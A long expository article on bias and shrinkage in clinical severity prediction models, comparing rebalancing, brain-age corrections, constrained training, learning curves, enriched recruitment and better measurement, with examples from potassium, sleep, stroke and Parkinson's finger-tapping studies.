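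They also repeated the experiment on eight versions of the dataset with different degrees of imbalance. Dist Loss had the lowest few-shot error in six of them and second lowest in the other two. LDS had helped considerably in the main experiment, but here it changed the few-shot error by between −0.14 and +0.03 mmol/l, and increased it in three of the eight versions. The benefit of LDS therefore depends heavily on the shape of the distribution.

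### A health score from sleep recordings

*Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* introduced LDS, FDS and a set of benchmarks in 2021. One clinical benchmark uses full-night recordings of brain activity, heart activity and breathing to predict how people rate their general health from 0 to 100 on a questionnaire. It has 1,892 people in the training set and 369 in a balanced test set.

| Method | Many-shot MAE | Medium-shot MAE | Few-shot MAE | Overall MAE |
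|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.47 | 13.98 | 16.94 | 15.36 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 11.84 | 13.12 | 16.02 | 14.39 |
| Weights with LDS | 11.66 | 12.77 | 16.05 | 14.14 |
| Weights with FDS | 11.12 | 12.29 | 15.53 | 13.91 |
| Weights with LDS and FDS | 11.12 | 12.18 | 15.07 | 13.76 |

Unlike in the potassium experiment, the error fell in every region, so the improvement was not just a trade of accuracy on common scores for accuracy on rare ones. A change in patient mix alone would not be expected to help the many-shot region. The weights or the smoothing may have stopped the network from fitting chance details of a small training set. The error on rare scores fell only modestly, though, and 15 points on a 100-point scale is still large.

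The benchmark has had little influence on later research. Puetz and colleagues note that its training data contain only 21 different scores and that it has no public training code. Their April 2026 review surveyed 15 papers proposing methods for imbalanced regression. Fourteen used at least one image benchmark, usually for estimating age from faces. Only three used recordings over time, and each used a different dataset, so nobody can compare their results directly.

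### Ten training runs per method

Puetz and colleagues tested six methods on nine sensor tasks. One task was to estimate heart rate from wearable sensors, with 51,757 training examples. Others involved air pollution, battery charge and the movement of racing cars. They trained every method ten times on each task, each time with a different random starting point and a different split between training and validation data.

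LDS and square-root inverse weights give more weight to errors on cases with rarer scores, while Focal-L1 gives more weight to larger errors, whatever the score. ConR and RnC train the network to produce different internal features for cases with different scores. UVote combines several prediction units within one network.

The table gives the scaled balanced error (bMASE), where 1 is the error of a constant prediction and lower is better. The second row is a network of the same design trained on squared error. The other networks started from absolute error.

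| Method | Heart rate | Airborne particles (PM10) | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, absolute error | 0.128 | 0.687 | 0.216 |
| No correction, squared error | 0.081 | 0.642 | 0.174 |
| LDS | 0.113 | 0.477 | 0.200 |
| Square-root inverse weights | 0.123 | 0.623 | 0.208 |
| Focal-L1 | 0.075 | 0.617 | 0.214 |
| UVote | 0.078 | 0.679 | 0.173 |
| ConR | 0.193 | 0.679 | 0.234 |
| RnC | 0.092 | 0.666 | 0.331 |

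For heart rate, the balanced MAE was about 5.2 beats per minute without correction, 3.0 with Focal-L1 and 7.8 with ConR. The ConR result is very uncertain, with a bMASE of 0.193 ± 0.092 (95% confidence interval). Focal-L1 reduced the error most at high heart rates and slightly elsewhere, so it improved predictions of rare values without worsening those of common ones.

Much of this improvement does not require a correction for rarity. Switching from absolute to squared error lowered the heart-rate figure from 0.128 to 0.081, close to the best method's 0.075. Across all nine tasks, the uncorrected network trained on squared error nearly matched UVote, the best of the six methods. Squared error gives large errors extra weight, as Focal-L1 does, which may be why both did well on heart rate. A researcher who compares a new method only with a model trained on absolute error could overestimate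 the value of rebalancing.

Rebalancing itself helped most clearly on particle pollution. LDS reduced the balanced error to 0.477, compared with 0.642 for the squared-error network. The tradeoff was larger errors at common pollution levels.

Errors varied most from one training run to the next in bins with few cases. For the uncorrected network, the rank correlation between the number of cases in a bin and the variation in error ranged from −0.57 to −0.95 across tasks. The most accurate correction method for each task had a similar or stronger correlation. On the particle task, the confidence interval for the uncorrected network's average error was ±0.6 units in the many-shot region and ±36.5 units in the few-shot region.

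Small differences between methods are hard to interpret without a measure of variation between runs. In the potassium experiment, Dist Loss had a few-shot error 0.088 mmol/l lower than Balanced MSE, but Nie and colleagues don't report this variation, so the difference could be due to chance. The 0.44 mmol/l improvement over the uncorrected model is more convincing because several methods improved on that model.

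Giving rare cases more weight can also amplify noise. Puetz and colleagues compared each training case with the 20 cases that had the most similar inputs and measured how much their true values differed. For particle pollution, the disagreement at high values was more than 3.5 times the overall variance, while for heart rate it was fairly even across the scale. Where data are sparse, though, the 20 nearest cases may not be very similar, so this measure does not fully separate noise from scarcity.

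### The calibration objection

Rebalancing can make predictions wrong for ordinary patients, because it calibrates the model for a population in which severe cases are more common than they really are. In the finger-tapping example, the rebalanced model predicts an average grade of 1.55 across the original population, while the true average is 1.1.

The strongest clinical evidence comes from models that predict the probability of a disease or event. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. They trained models on the original data and on three versions with equal numbers of benign and malignant cases, made by removing benign cases, repeating malignant ones, or adding synthetic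 malignant cases with SMOTE.

All the models separated malignant from benign tumours about equally well, with areas under the curve of 0.79 to 0.80, but the rebalanced models gave odds of malignancy that were about 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. The training data had 2,177 benign and 518 malignant cases, a ratio of 4.2 to 1, so balancing them should multiply the odds by 4.2, which is close to the observed error. At 4.2 times the true odds, a woman with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of about 51%.

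Rebalancing made the models detect more cancers at the usual 50% cut-off, where the original model detected only about 30%. But lowering the original model's cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant cases in the training data, had a similar effect, with about 70% to 75% of cancers detected. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the original model's probabilities and choose a cut-off that reflects how serious each kind of mistake is.

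Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Tipping the Balance*, which tested the same three corrections with several types of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The area under the curve fell by 0.002 to 0.010, and the predicted probabilities became less accurate. They also cite simulations by Carriero and collaborators in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the predictions.

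### How far the classification results carry over

Rebalancing the patient mix also affects regression, because it changes which scores a model treats as common and therefore its prediction for every ambiguous patient. The doubled error on common potassium values is consistent with this, but Nie and colleagues do not report signed bias, so the direction of those errors is unknown.

Moving the cut-off can also work for severity scores. In the example with a mean of 20 and an R² of 0.5, ideal rebalancing doubles each prediction's distance from 20. A clinic that follows up patients with a rebalanced prediction above 30 would select the same people as one that uses the original predictions and a cut-off of 25, so rebalancing would not help it find more of the severe patients.

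Real networks may behave differently, because rebalancing can change which features they learn. The sleep study found lower errors for both rare and common scores, which simply stretching the predictions would be unlikely to produce. The risk models predicted only whether an event would happen, so those studies did not measure errors at different levels of severity. They are good evidence that rebalancing distorts predictions, but weaker evidence that it never improves how a regression model ranks patients.

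A cut-off doesn't help when a doctor needs the number itself, for example to decide a dose or follow a patient's progress. One alternative is a model that predicts the probability of each range of values. For one patient, it might predict an average potassium of 4.8 and a 15% chance of a value above 6. The clinic could act on that probability without making the average prediction less accurate for other patients.

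### Weights that reflect costs

Supporters of rebalancing can reply that some errors matter more than others. Nie and colleagues argue that abnormal potassium can be fatal, whereas an inaccurate prediction within the normal range has little effect. On this view, better predictions of rare values justify larger errors on common ones. This argument is reasonable when the model must output a single number and someone will act on it directly.

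The harm caused by errors on severe cases does not justify inverse-frequency weights, because rarity is not a measure of harm. In the US depression figures, 2.9% of adults are severely depressed and 78.6% have minimal symptoms, so inverse-frequency weights would make an error on a severely depressed person count 27 times as much as an error on someone with minimal symptoms. In a psychiatric clinic with equal numbers of both, the two errors would count the same, although the harm to the patient would not have changed.

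If the aim is to reflect the harm errors cause, clinicians need to estimate how much worse one error is than another, and developers can use those estimates as weights. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues describe how a risk cut-off expresses the same judgement, since treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

Weights are also appropriate when the model will be used on a different mix of patients than it was trained on. The weight for each score is then its share of the new population divided by its share of the training data. If 5% of training patients are severe but 30% of the clinic's patients will be, severe patients get a weight of 6 and the others get 0.74. These weights keep the predictions calibrated for the clinic if patients with the same score have the same mix of features in the clinic as in the training data.

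## Correcting the bias directly: evidence from brain-age models

Developers can also correct a model's predictions without changing its training, using the shrinkage they measured in people whose true values they know. Most research on these corrections concerns models that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. The corrections can remove nearly all of the average bias, but they usually make individual predictions less accurate when the true value is unknown.

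### Age as a score without rating errors

A brain-age model learns from scans of healthy people to predict a person's age. Researchers already know the true age and subtract it from the prediction to get the **brain age gap**, because a brain that looks older than it is may be a sign of disease. The gap is equivalent to the signed error of a severity model.

Age is a good test of shrinkage because researchers know it almost exactly, so label noise can't explain the errors. Lee and Chen trained kernel ridge regression on 39 measurements of the brain's white matter from 500 people aged 45 to 82 in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on 500 others. The model overestimated the age of the youngest quarter by 7.3 years on average and underestimated that of the oldest quarter by 6.3. The published figures imply that the ages had a standard deviation of 7.6 years and that R² was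 0.36. From these values, the shrinkage formula predicts an average error of a little over 6 years in each of these quarters.

Penalties and noisy features, described earlier, both flatten predictions. Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019) add a third cause in *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging*, which is admitting only a limited range of ages to a study. In the UK Biobank example, the slope of predicted age on true age was 0.33, close to the R² of 0.36, so the penalty probably added little to the shrinkage that occurs without one.

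Brain-age models can make their largest errors in the middle of the age range. In *Brain Age Estimation From MRI Using Cascade Networks with Ranking Loss*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) merged three datasets with many young and many old people but fewer between 40 and 60. The average age was 55, so the scarce ages were close to the mean. All the models made their largest errors there, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the lack of training data. This is better evidence for an effect of scarcity than most clinical error tables, because an effect of distance from the mean would make errors largest at the ends. It is not conclusive, because a middle-aged brain can be mistaken for a younger or an older one, and the models may have identified which dataset a scan came from, which would have helped most at the ends.

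### Subtracting the trend

The usual correction has four steps:

1. Predict the ages of people whose true ages are known, preferably people the model was not trained on.
2. Fit a straight line, predicted age = α × true age + β.
3. For each new person, subtract the line's value at their true age from their prediction. The result is the corrected gap.
4. Add the true age to get a "corrected predicted age".

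Fitting the line to the gap instead of the predicted age gives the same result.

Suppose the line is 0.5 × true age + 32, and the model predicts 70 for a woman of 80. Her raw gap is −10 years, which suggests an unusually young brain. But the line's value at 80 is 72, so the average 80-year-old has a gap of −8. Subtracting that from her raw gap gives a corrected gap of −2 and a corrected predicted age of 78.

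This correction is useful when researchers relate the gap to another measure. Butler, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Pitfalls in Brain Age Analyses*, studied 862 young people who had met screening criteria for a mental illness. Performance on complex thinking tasks correlated at −0.30 with the raw gap and at −0.01 with the corrected gap. Older participants did better on the tasks and had more negative gaps, so the original correlation came from age.

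The same problem arises with cognitive scores, which are closer to clinical severity than age is. Some researchers predict these scores from brain measurements and treat the difference between actual and predicted scores as a sign of resilience. According to *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience*, this difference is correlated with the actual score for the same statistical reason, and the correlation is stronger when the brain measurements predict the score poorly.

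### Why the correction can't be used on a new patient

Step 3 requires the true value. Suppose a man of 60 also gets a prediction of 70. The table compares the correction above with rescaling, which uses only the prediction and the fitted line.

| True age | Prediction | Corrected with true age | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 78 | 76 |
| 60 | 70 | 68 | 76 |

The model made the same prediction for both people, so the 10-year difference between 78 and 68 comes entirely from their true ages. With a slope of 0.5, the correction adds half of each person's true age to the prediction.

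A clinic could correct a model's severity estimate this way only if it already knew the patient's true score, in which case it would not need the model. In the earlier worked example, where the mean was 20 and R² was 0.5, the correction would add 12.5 points for a patient with a true score of 45 and nothing for a patient with a true score of 20.

### How the correction inflates accuracy

Some studies have reported the accuracy of the corrected predicted age as if it were the model's own. Butler and colleagues derive the resulting correlation with true age for a linear model fitted and corrected on the same data:

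correlation after correction = 1 / √(1 + R²(1 − R²))

The corrected correlation between predicted and true age never falls below 0.89, even for a bad model. A model with an R² of 0.5 has an uncorrected correlation of 0.71, which the correction raises to 0.89. As R² approaches zero, the corrected correlation approaches 1, because a useless model predicts nearly the same age for everyone and the correction then adds back almost all of each person's true age. In one published example listed by Butler and colleagues, the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.99.

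de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, found the same inflation in about 37,000 people from UK Biobank. The correction raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.90 and lowered the MAE from 4.14 to 2.97 years. Fitting the line on half of the people and correcting the other half made almost no difference, because the correction still used the true ages of the people being tested. The researchers also shuffled the ages of up to 75% of participants at random to create worse models. The worst models improved most after correction.

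Choosing a correction by its accuracy therefore favours one that uses the true age. *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment* compared three corrections and adopted the true-age version because it had the lowest MAE. In *The brain age gap as a predictor of alcohol initiation in adolescence*, the raw predictions correlated only weakly with age (0.24), but the correction reduced the MAE from 2.28 to 1.43 years. Both studies needed the corrected gap for later analyses, where using true age is legitimate, but the lower MAE does not measure how well the scans predict age. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may be inappropriate for evaluation because it requires the age the model is supposed to estimate.

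### Rescaling the predictions alone

Rescaling reverses the fitted line:

rescaled prediction = (prediction − β) / α

For the predictions of 70 in the table, this is (70 − 32) / 0.5 = 76. Developers can fit α and β on one group and apply them to people whose true values are unknown, as *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* did for a test set without ages. The group used for fitting has to be large enough, and *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* points out that nobody can estimate the bias from a single patient's scan.

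Dividing by α also enlarges the random errors. Sun, Dalton and colleagues (2025), in *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*, predicted the ages of 708 people from brain activity connected with the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Rescaling removed the bias but raised the MAE from 7.30 to 8.79 years and the variance of the errors from 81 to 123. They chose to report the uncorrected predictions.

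The cost depends on R². For a calibrated model, rescaling divides the RMSE by √R², so

RMSE after rescaling = standard deviation of true scores × √((1 − R²) / R²)

Correcting the bias adds little error when the model is very accurate. In *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis*, a correction reduced the correlation between gap and age from −0.24 to −0.03, while the MAE rose only from 2.81 to 2.89 years. The original correlation implies an R² of about 0.94, for which the formula predicts an increase of about 3%, matching the observed increase.

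If R² is below 0.5, the rescaled predictions have a larger RMSE than predicting the mean for everyone. Rescaling still makes predictions more accurate on average for patients far enough from the mean, because it removes more error from bias than it adds in random error. Under joint normality, these are patients more than √(1 + 1/R²) standard deviations from the mean. RMSE in the table is in standard deviations of the true score.

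| R² | RMSE before | RMSE after | Distance beyond which rescaling helps | Share of patients helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 2.0 | 4.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 8.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 13.4% |

About half of the patients the correction helps are at the mild end. It also helps the most severely ill patients, but it makes predictions less accurate for nearly everyone else, including many who are moderately ill.

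The walking-video study by Eguchi and colleagues illustrates how rescaling would change a real severity score. The slope of predicted on true motor scores was 0.53, and the fitted line's intercept (β) is about 10.4.

| True score | Signed bias before | Signed bias after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| 11–20 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| 21–30 | +1.0 | +5.2 |
| 31–40 | −5.0 | +2.3 |
| 41–108 | −14.0 | −3.9 |

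Most of the underestimate in the top band disappears, but the RMSE over all videos rises from about 8.7 points to about 11. Predictions in the 21–30 band become clearly too high, because a straight line does not fit the pattern of errors exactly. The estimate is also optimistic, because the correction was fitted and tested on the same 73 videos.

Like rebalancing, rescaling also spoils calibration. In the worked example, it would change a prediction of 32.5, which is right on average, to 45.

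### Forcing the averages to match during training

Lee and Chen propose building the correction into training. Their method splits the training cases into two groups, those below the mean of the true values and those above it. It then fits the model by minimising squared error plus the usual penalty, while requiring the average prediction in each group to equal that group's true average. The trained model needs only the features, so it would work for a new patient.

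They tested constrained versions of lasso and kernel ridge regression on UK Biobank and on the Human Connectome Project's study of ageing. The second dataset had 662 people aged 36 to 90, and each run used 300 of them for training. The table shows averages over 100 runs, in years.

| Dataset and method | Bias, youngest quarter | Bias, oldest quarter | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, kernel ridge | +7.3 | −6.3 | 6.1 |
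| UK Biobank, constrained kernel ridge | +1.5 | +0.1 | 10.8 |
| UK Biobank, lasso | +7.7 | −6.7 | 6.2 |
| UK Biobank, constrained lasso | +2.0 | −0.9 | 9.8 |
| Connectome, kernel ridge | +10.4 | −8.5 | 9.4 |
| Connectome, constrained kernel ridge | +3.8 | −0.2 | 13.0 |
| Connectome, lasso | +9.0 | −7.0 | 9.1 |
| Connectome, constrained lasso | +3.8 | −0.8 | 10.1 |

The constraints removed nearly all of the bias in the oldest quarter and more than half of it in the youngest. Lee and Chen consider the increase in RMSE "not critical" given this improvement. This judgment is hard to accept for UK Biobank, where the squared error of kernel ridge regression tripled. Both constrained models were less accurate than ignoring the scans and predicting the average age for everyone, which would give an RMSE of about 7.6 years.

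Predictions probably became less accurate even for the oldest quarter. If the random errors were about the same size at every age, the RMSE in that quarter rose from about 8 years to about 11. The predictions were no longer too low on average, but their errors were larger.

The constrained lasso did better on the Connectome data. Its RMSE rose by only 11%, to 10.1 years, well below the 14.2 that predicting the average would give. Rescaling the ordinary lasso to remove all its bias would have given an RMSE of about 11.8 years, although the constrained version left a little bias in place. For kernel ridge regression, rescaling would have been slightly more accurate than the constraints on both datasets, so the constraints are not consistently better than rescaling.

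Lee and Chen's view is more reasonable when the aim is to estimate a group's average. For 100 people from the oldest quarter of UK Biobank, random errors of 10.8 years would largely cancel, leaving an error of about 1.1 years in the average. The ordinary model's underestimate of 6.3 years would remain however large the group. A hospital tracking the average severity on a ward might therefore prefer unbiased predictions, while a doctor deciding how to treat one patient would usually be better off with the shrunken prediction.

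Other methods also act during training. Treder, Shock and colleagues (2021), in *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models*, add a correlation constraint to control the bias, and *A Skewed Loss Function for Correcting Predictive Bias in Brain Age Prediction* changes the loss. No method can make predictions from a given set of features correlate more strongly with the true scores than m(x), the average true score of patients with those features. A method that removes the shrinkage completely must therefore have an RMSE at least as large as the rescaling formula gives for the best possible R². With an R² of 0.33, that minimum is 1.4 standard deviations of the true score. Better measurements that raised R² to 0.8 would lower the minimum to 0.5 and cut the uncorrected model's bias by 70%.

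## Changing the data: more severe patients and cleaner measurements

Developers can add information about severe patients by recruiting more of them or by measuring patients more accurately, whereas changing the loss function or correcting the predictions adds none. Both take money and effort, so it helps to know beforehand which one would reduce the error in the severe band.

### Learning curves by severity band

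A **learning curve** plots a model's test error against the number of training patients. To draw one for a severity band, developers train on increasing shares of their data, as described earlier, and measure the error in that band on a fixed test set. They then fit a curve such as

error = a / nᵇ + c

where n is the number of training patients and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The table shows two invented models with the same error at 100 patients. In both, b is 0.5, so using four times as many patients halves the part of the error above c.

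| Training patients | Severe-band MAE, model A | Severe-band MAE, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 400 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 1,600 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 9.0 |

More patients would help model A, while model B needs better measurements or a more flexible design. *How to use learning curves to evaluate the sample size*, a guide based on malaria prediction, recommends also checking the error on the training data. If training error is low but test error is high, the model has fitted chance details, and more patients should help. If both are high, the model may be too simple or its features may be ambiguous.

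### Which gaps call for more patients

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, the 2018 paper by Chen, Johansson and Sontag, split error into noise, bias and variance and proposed fitting a separate curve for each group of people. Its clinical experiment used notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care for 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. The model predicted whether each patient would die in hospital, and the researchers compared its errors across five ethnic groups.

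Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained their model on increasingly large samples and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. Errors fell in every group and some of the gaps between groups narrowed, so more patients would probably help these groups. Among cancer patients, however, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the curves of error against sample size suggested that more patients would not reduce the error. For these patients, the researchers recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead, but did not test whether these would help.

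The clinical experiment was a classification task, but the paper's supplement includes a regression task, predicting book ratings from 13,244 reviews. Books by women made up 18% of the reviews and had a mean squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.22 for books by men. The researchers then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939. As they increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that to the full 1,939, the error for women's books fell below the error for men's. Using more words as features reduced the error for both groups but didn't change the gap.

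The fitted curves for book ratings also show the danger of extrapolating. They imply that with unlimited reviews the squared error would fall to about 0.001, so the text would predict a reader's rating almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. The paper warns that c is difficult to estimate from samples of practical size.

### Learning curves for clinical regression models

Published learning curves for clinical regression models apparently don't separate severity bands. In *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms* (2024), Bourached, Bonkhoff and colleagues predicted stroke severity from the location of damage on brain scans. The severity scale runs from 0 to 42, and the median score was 4. They trained a linear model and a neural network on 100, 300 and 900 patients, and repeated this for 500 random splits of the data.

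R² rose from 0.28 to 0.32 for the linear model and from 0.25 to 0.34 for the network. The network's average underestimate for a patient 15 points above the mean would fall from about 11 points to 10 by the earlier shrinkage formula, which is only approximate for such skewed scores. That is a small improvement for nine times as many patients. Bourached and colleagues expect further gains from larger samples and from adding information such as the patient's symptoms. They reported accuracy by age, sex and hospital group but not by severity, so the effect on severe strokes is unknown.

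The number of patients needed also varies between groups. *General versus site specific quantile random forest models* used a model that predicts the results of quality checks on radiotherapy plans, and plotted its error against the number of training plans for each part of the body. The error levelled off at about 80 plans for the urinary and genital group (excluding the prostate), 320 for the head and neck, and 960 for the prostate. The paper attributes the difference to how much the plans vary within each group. A severity band with 100 patients could therefore have enough data for one task and far too little for another.

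Extra patients may improve predictions only for people who resemble them. *QTcNet*, a model that measures the timing of the heartbeat from ECGs, was trained on recordings from two sources. Continuing to add recordings from the larger source reduced the error only on test recordings from that source, while the mean absolute error on expert-labelled test sets began to rise. The final training set used 60,150 recordings from each source. The sources did not represent different levels of severity, but the result suggests that adding thousands of mild patients may not improve predictions for severe ones.

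### Recruiting severe patients on purpose

If 5% of a clinic's patients are severe, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them. A study could instead recruit 500 severe patients and 500 others. Testing a model on this enriched sample would give a much more precise estimate of its error in the severe band. If absolute errors vary as much as they did in the top band of the gait study, the standard error of the mean absolute error would fall from 0.65 points to 0.21.

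To estimate performance in the ordinary population, the researchers weight patients as they would for a clinic with a different mix of patients. Severe patients get a weight of 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1, and the others get 1.9. If the MAE is 14 for severe patients and 4 for the others, the unweighted average is 9.0 and the weighted average is 4.5. If the researchers selected patients only by their true scores, they can calculate the error within each narrow severity band without weights. They still need weights for R² and for any check that groups patients by predicted score.

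True scores are often unknown before the examination, so a study may have to recruit by hospital ward or disease stage instead of by score. The weights then have to reflect each patient's chance of selection, but they can't correct for a ward whose patients differ in other ways from people with the same score elsewhere.

Unlike synthetic cases, an enriched training set adds new observations of severe patients. Training on it without weights would make predictions too high for ordinary patients, as rebalancing does. The weights above keep the model calibrated for the clinic while its predictions for severe patients become less erratic.

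*Representation Matters* shows why some enrichment can reduce even the overall error. It models a group's error as having one part that shrinks as the number of patients in that group grows and another that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. When groups benefit equally from additional data, the sample that minimises the population's error has a higher proportion of the smaller group than the population does. For example, if the first part falls as 1/n, where n is the number of patients in the group, each group's best share of the sample is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group that makes up 5% of the population should make up about 19% of the sample. In the paper's experiments, giving an underrepresented group more weight could help, but less than collecting a better mix of data.

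Increasing a subgroup's share of the training data doesn't always make the model more accurate for that subgroup. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) cites experiments in which it had little or no effect, and argues that the effect depends on how distinctly the model represents the subgroups internally. This finding may not apply to severity, because changing the mix of severity scores also shifts the predictions for ambiguous patients.

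Two studies described earlier used enriched samples. The potassium experiment had a balanced test set, and Chen and Huang's depression study had three equal groups. Neither study compared its model with one trained on an ordinary sample of the same size, so neither shows the effect of enriching the training data.

### Later finger-tapping datasets

The Personalized Parkinson Project, a Dutch study of people diagnosed less than five years earlier, has since produced a much larger set of finger-tapping videos. *Interpretable and granular video-based quantification of motor characteristics from the finger-tapping test* (Zarrat Ehsan, Tangermann and colleagues, 2026) used 4,073 of them, and an earlier version, *Interpretable and Granular Video-Based Quantification of Motor Characteristics*, used 485. The table compares both with the 2023 home-video study by Islam and colleagues.

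| | Home videos, 2023 | Parkinson project, 2025 | Parkinson project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 250 | 74 | 446 |
| Videos | 489 | 485 | 4,073 |
| Videos at score 3 | 54 | 219 | 1,196 |
| Videos at score 4 | 5 | 12 | 72 |
| Output | Number from 0 to 4 | Five classes | Three classes |
| Accuracy | 51% after rounding | 56% | 56% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the most common class | 37% | 45% | 35% |

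Part of the increase in severe videos came from the timing of the recordings. Participants were filmed tapping after at least 12 hours without their Parkinson's medication and again after taking it. Their average score on the full motor examination was 35 before the medication and 30 afterwards. Filming patients off medication captures more severe symptoms without recruiting sicker people, but an early-stage patient who has skipped medication may move differently from a late-stage patient with the same score.

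The larger dataset did not clearly improve predictions. The 2025 model chose among all five scores and had a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, of 50%. The 2026 model reached 56% but chose among only three classes, with scores 0 and 1 merged into "mild" and scores 3 and 4 into "severe". Random guessing gives 20% with five classes and 33% with three, so the 2025 result is 37% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the 2026 result is 35%. The mix of scores and the rules for excluding videos also changed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having more data.

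Merging the classes also hides how well the model does on the sickest patients. The 72 videos at score 4 make up less than 6% of the "severe" class. The model could misclassify all of them and still get 94% of that class right.

Those 72 videos come from 48 people, enough for a useful estimate of the error at score 4. If absolute errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of their average would be about 0.07. Training a regression model on increasing shares of the 4,073 videos would show whether that error still falls as data is added. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues reported neither analysis.

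Other reported figures can be hard to interpret without a baseline. *From phenotype to biology*, a 2026 review, mentions a finger-tapping system with an "acceptable accuracy" of 88%. If this is the share of predictions within one point of the true score, always predicting a 3 would have achieved 84% on the 2025 project videos.

### Averaging repeated measurements

Severe patients' predictions also shrink because measurements are noisy. If the errors in repeated measurements are independent, averaging k of them raises the reliability ratio from r to

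kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of four measurements, each with a reliability of 0.6, therefore has a reliability of 2.4 / 2.8, or 0.86. The next table applies this to a feature that would explain 80% of the variation in scores if it were measured without error. The last column gives the average underestimate for a patient 25 points above the mean, after retraining on the averaged measurements.

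| Measurements averaged | Reliability | R² | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 6.5 |
| No measurement error | 1.00 | 0.80 | 5.0 |

The second measurement removes 3 points of the underestimate, while going from four measurements to eight removes only 1.4. Averaging helps less if the same problem, such as a badly placed camera, affects every recording. If half of the noise is shared in this way, averaging four recordings gives a reliability of only 0.71.

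The blood pressure study described earlier found a steeper relationship with disease when researchers averaged eight readings, as this theory predicts. As published, the Parkinson project can't provide a similar test for finger tapping, because its videos, about nine per person, come from different visits and medication states, and the researchers scored each one separately.

### Better tracking and more cameras

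Researchers can sometimes get a cleaner measurement from recordings they already have. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues extracted the same features once from the angle between the fingers and once from the distance between the fingertips, keeping the videos, types of model and testing procedure the same. Using the distance instead of the angle raised accuracy from 50% to 56% for LightGBM, and by about the same amount for the other two types of model. This strengthens the less certain result from the 2025 version.

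This is a controlled test of measurement quality, and the improvement required no additional patients. The result supports the view that noisy features limit these models. The paper does not report the improvement by severity, however, so the gain may have come mainly from mild or moderate cases.

More cameras could also help by recording movement in three dimensions. *TULIP Multi camera 3D Precision Assessment of Parkinsons Disease* (2024) describes a dataset of synchronised recordings from six cameras. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues report that three-dimensional features from this dataset predicted finger-tapping and walking scores better than two-dimensional ones. But the dataset has only 11 people with Parkinson's disease, too few to measure error by severity, and most homes don't have six synchronised cameras.

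### Quality checks that can exclude severe patients

Software can check a home recording immediately and ask the patient to repeat it if necessary. *NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data* (Islam, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for finger-tapping, smiling and speech. Three raters judged 31% of the 921 finger-tapping videos to be poor and another 18% to be borderline. On 121 test videos, the software identified 77% of the poor ones.

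The study did not test whether removing or repeating poor recordings makes severity predictions more accurate. It may not, because the 2023 study's model had nearly the same error on low-quality and high-quality videos. Islam, Park and colleagues propose comparing a severity model's results with no filter, a filter that keeps borderline videos, and a filter that accepts only good videos. The comparison should report the severe band separately.

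A quality check can also flag a recording as bad because the patient's symptoms are severe. The NeuroSift checklist rates a video as poor if it shows fewer than six taps or a pause of more than five seconds during the task. But long freezes and very few taps are signs of a score of 3 or 4 on the Parkinson's scale. The software might ask the sickest patients to repeat a test they have already done as well as they can. If researchers discard these recordings, they lose the severe cases they most need.

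Rules that exclude videos with poor visibility can also remove severe patients. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues excluded videos in which the hand was hidden or the tracking failed. They also report that some severely impaired patients could not raise their hands and rested them on the chair, which partly hid their fingers. It would be safer to request a new recording when the room is dark or the camera points the wrong way, and to send videos with few taps to a clinician.

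### More than one rater

Collecting more ratings of existing videos places no further burden on patients. In the Parkinson project, 3,699 videos had only one rating, about 90% of the videos for which the paper lists the number of ratings. Agreement between raters was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If we treat that figure as the reliability of a single rating, averaging three independent ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.76.

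The researchers instead removed videos whose ratings differed by two points or more. This can make training labels cleaner, but it also removes difficult cases from the test set, so accuracy can rise even if the model doesn't improve. They could apply the rule only to videos with several ratings, so most of the rating noise remained.

They also repeated the 2025 check, in which a new assessor rated videos where the model and the original rating disagreed widely. This time, the new rating agreed with the model in 27% of 34 cases and with the original rating in 31%, whereas in 2025 it had agreed with the model more often. Neither exercise measured how much the error in the severe band would change with better ratings.

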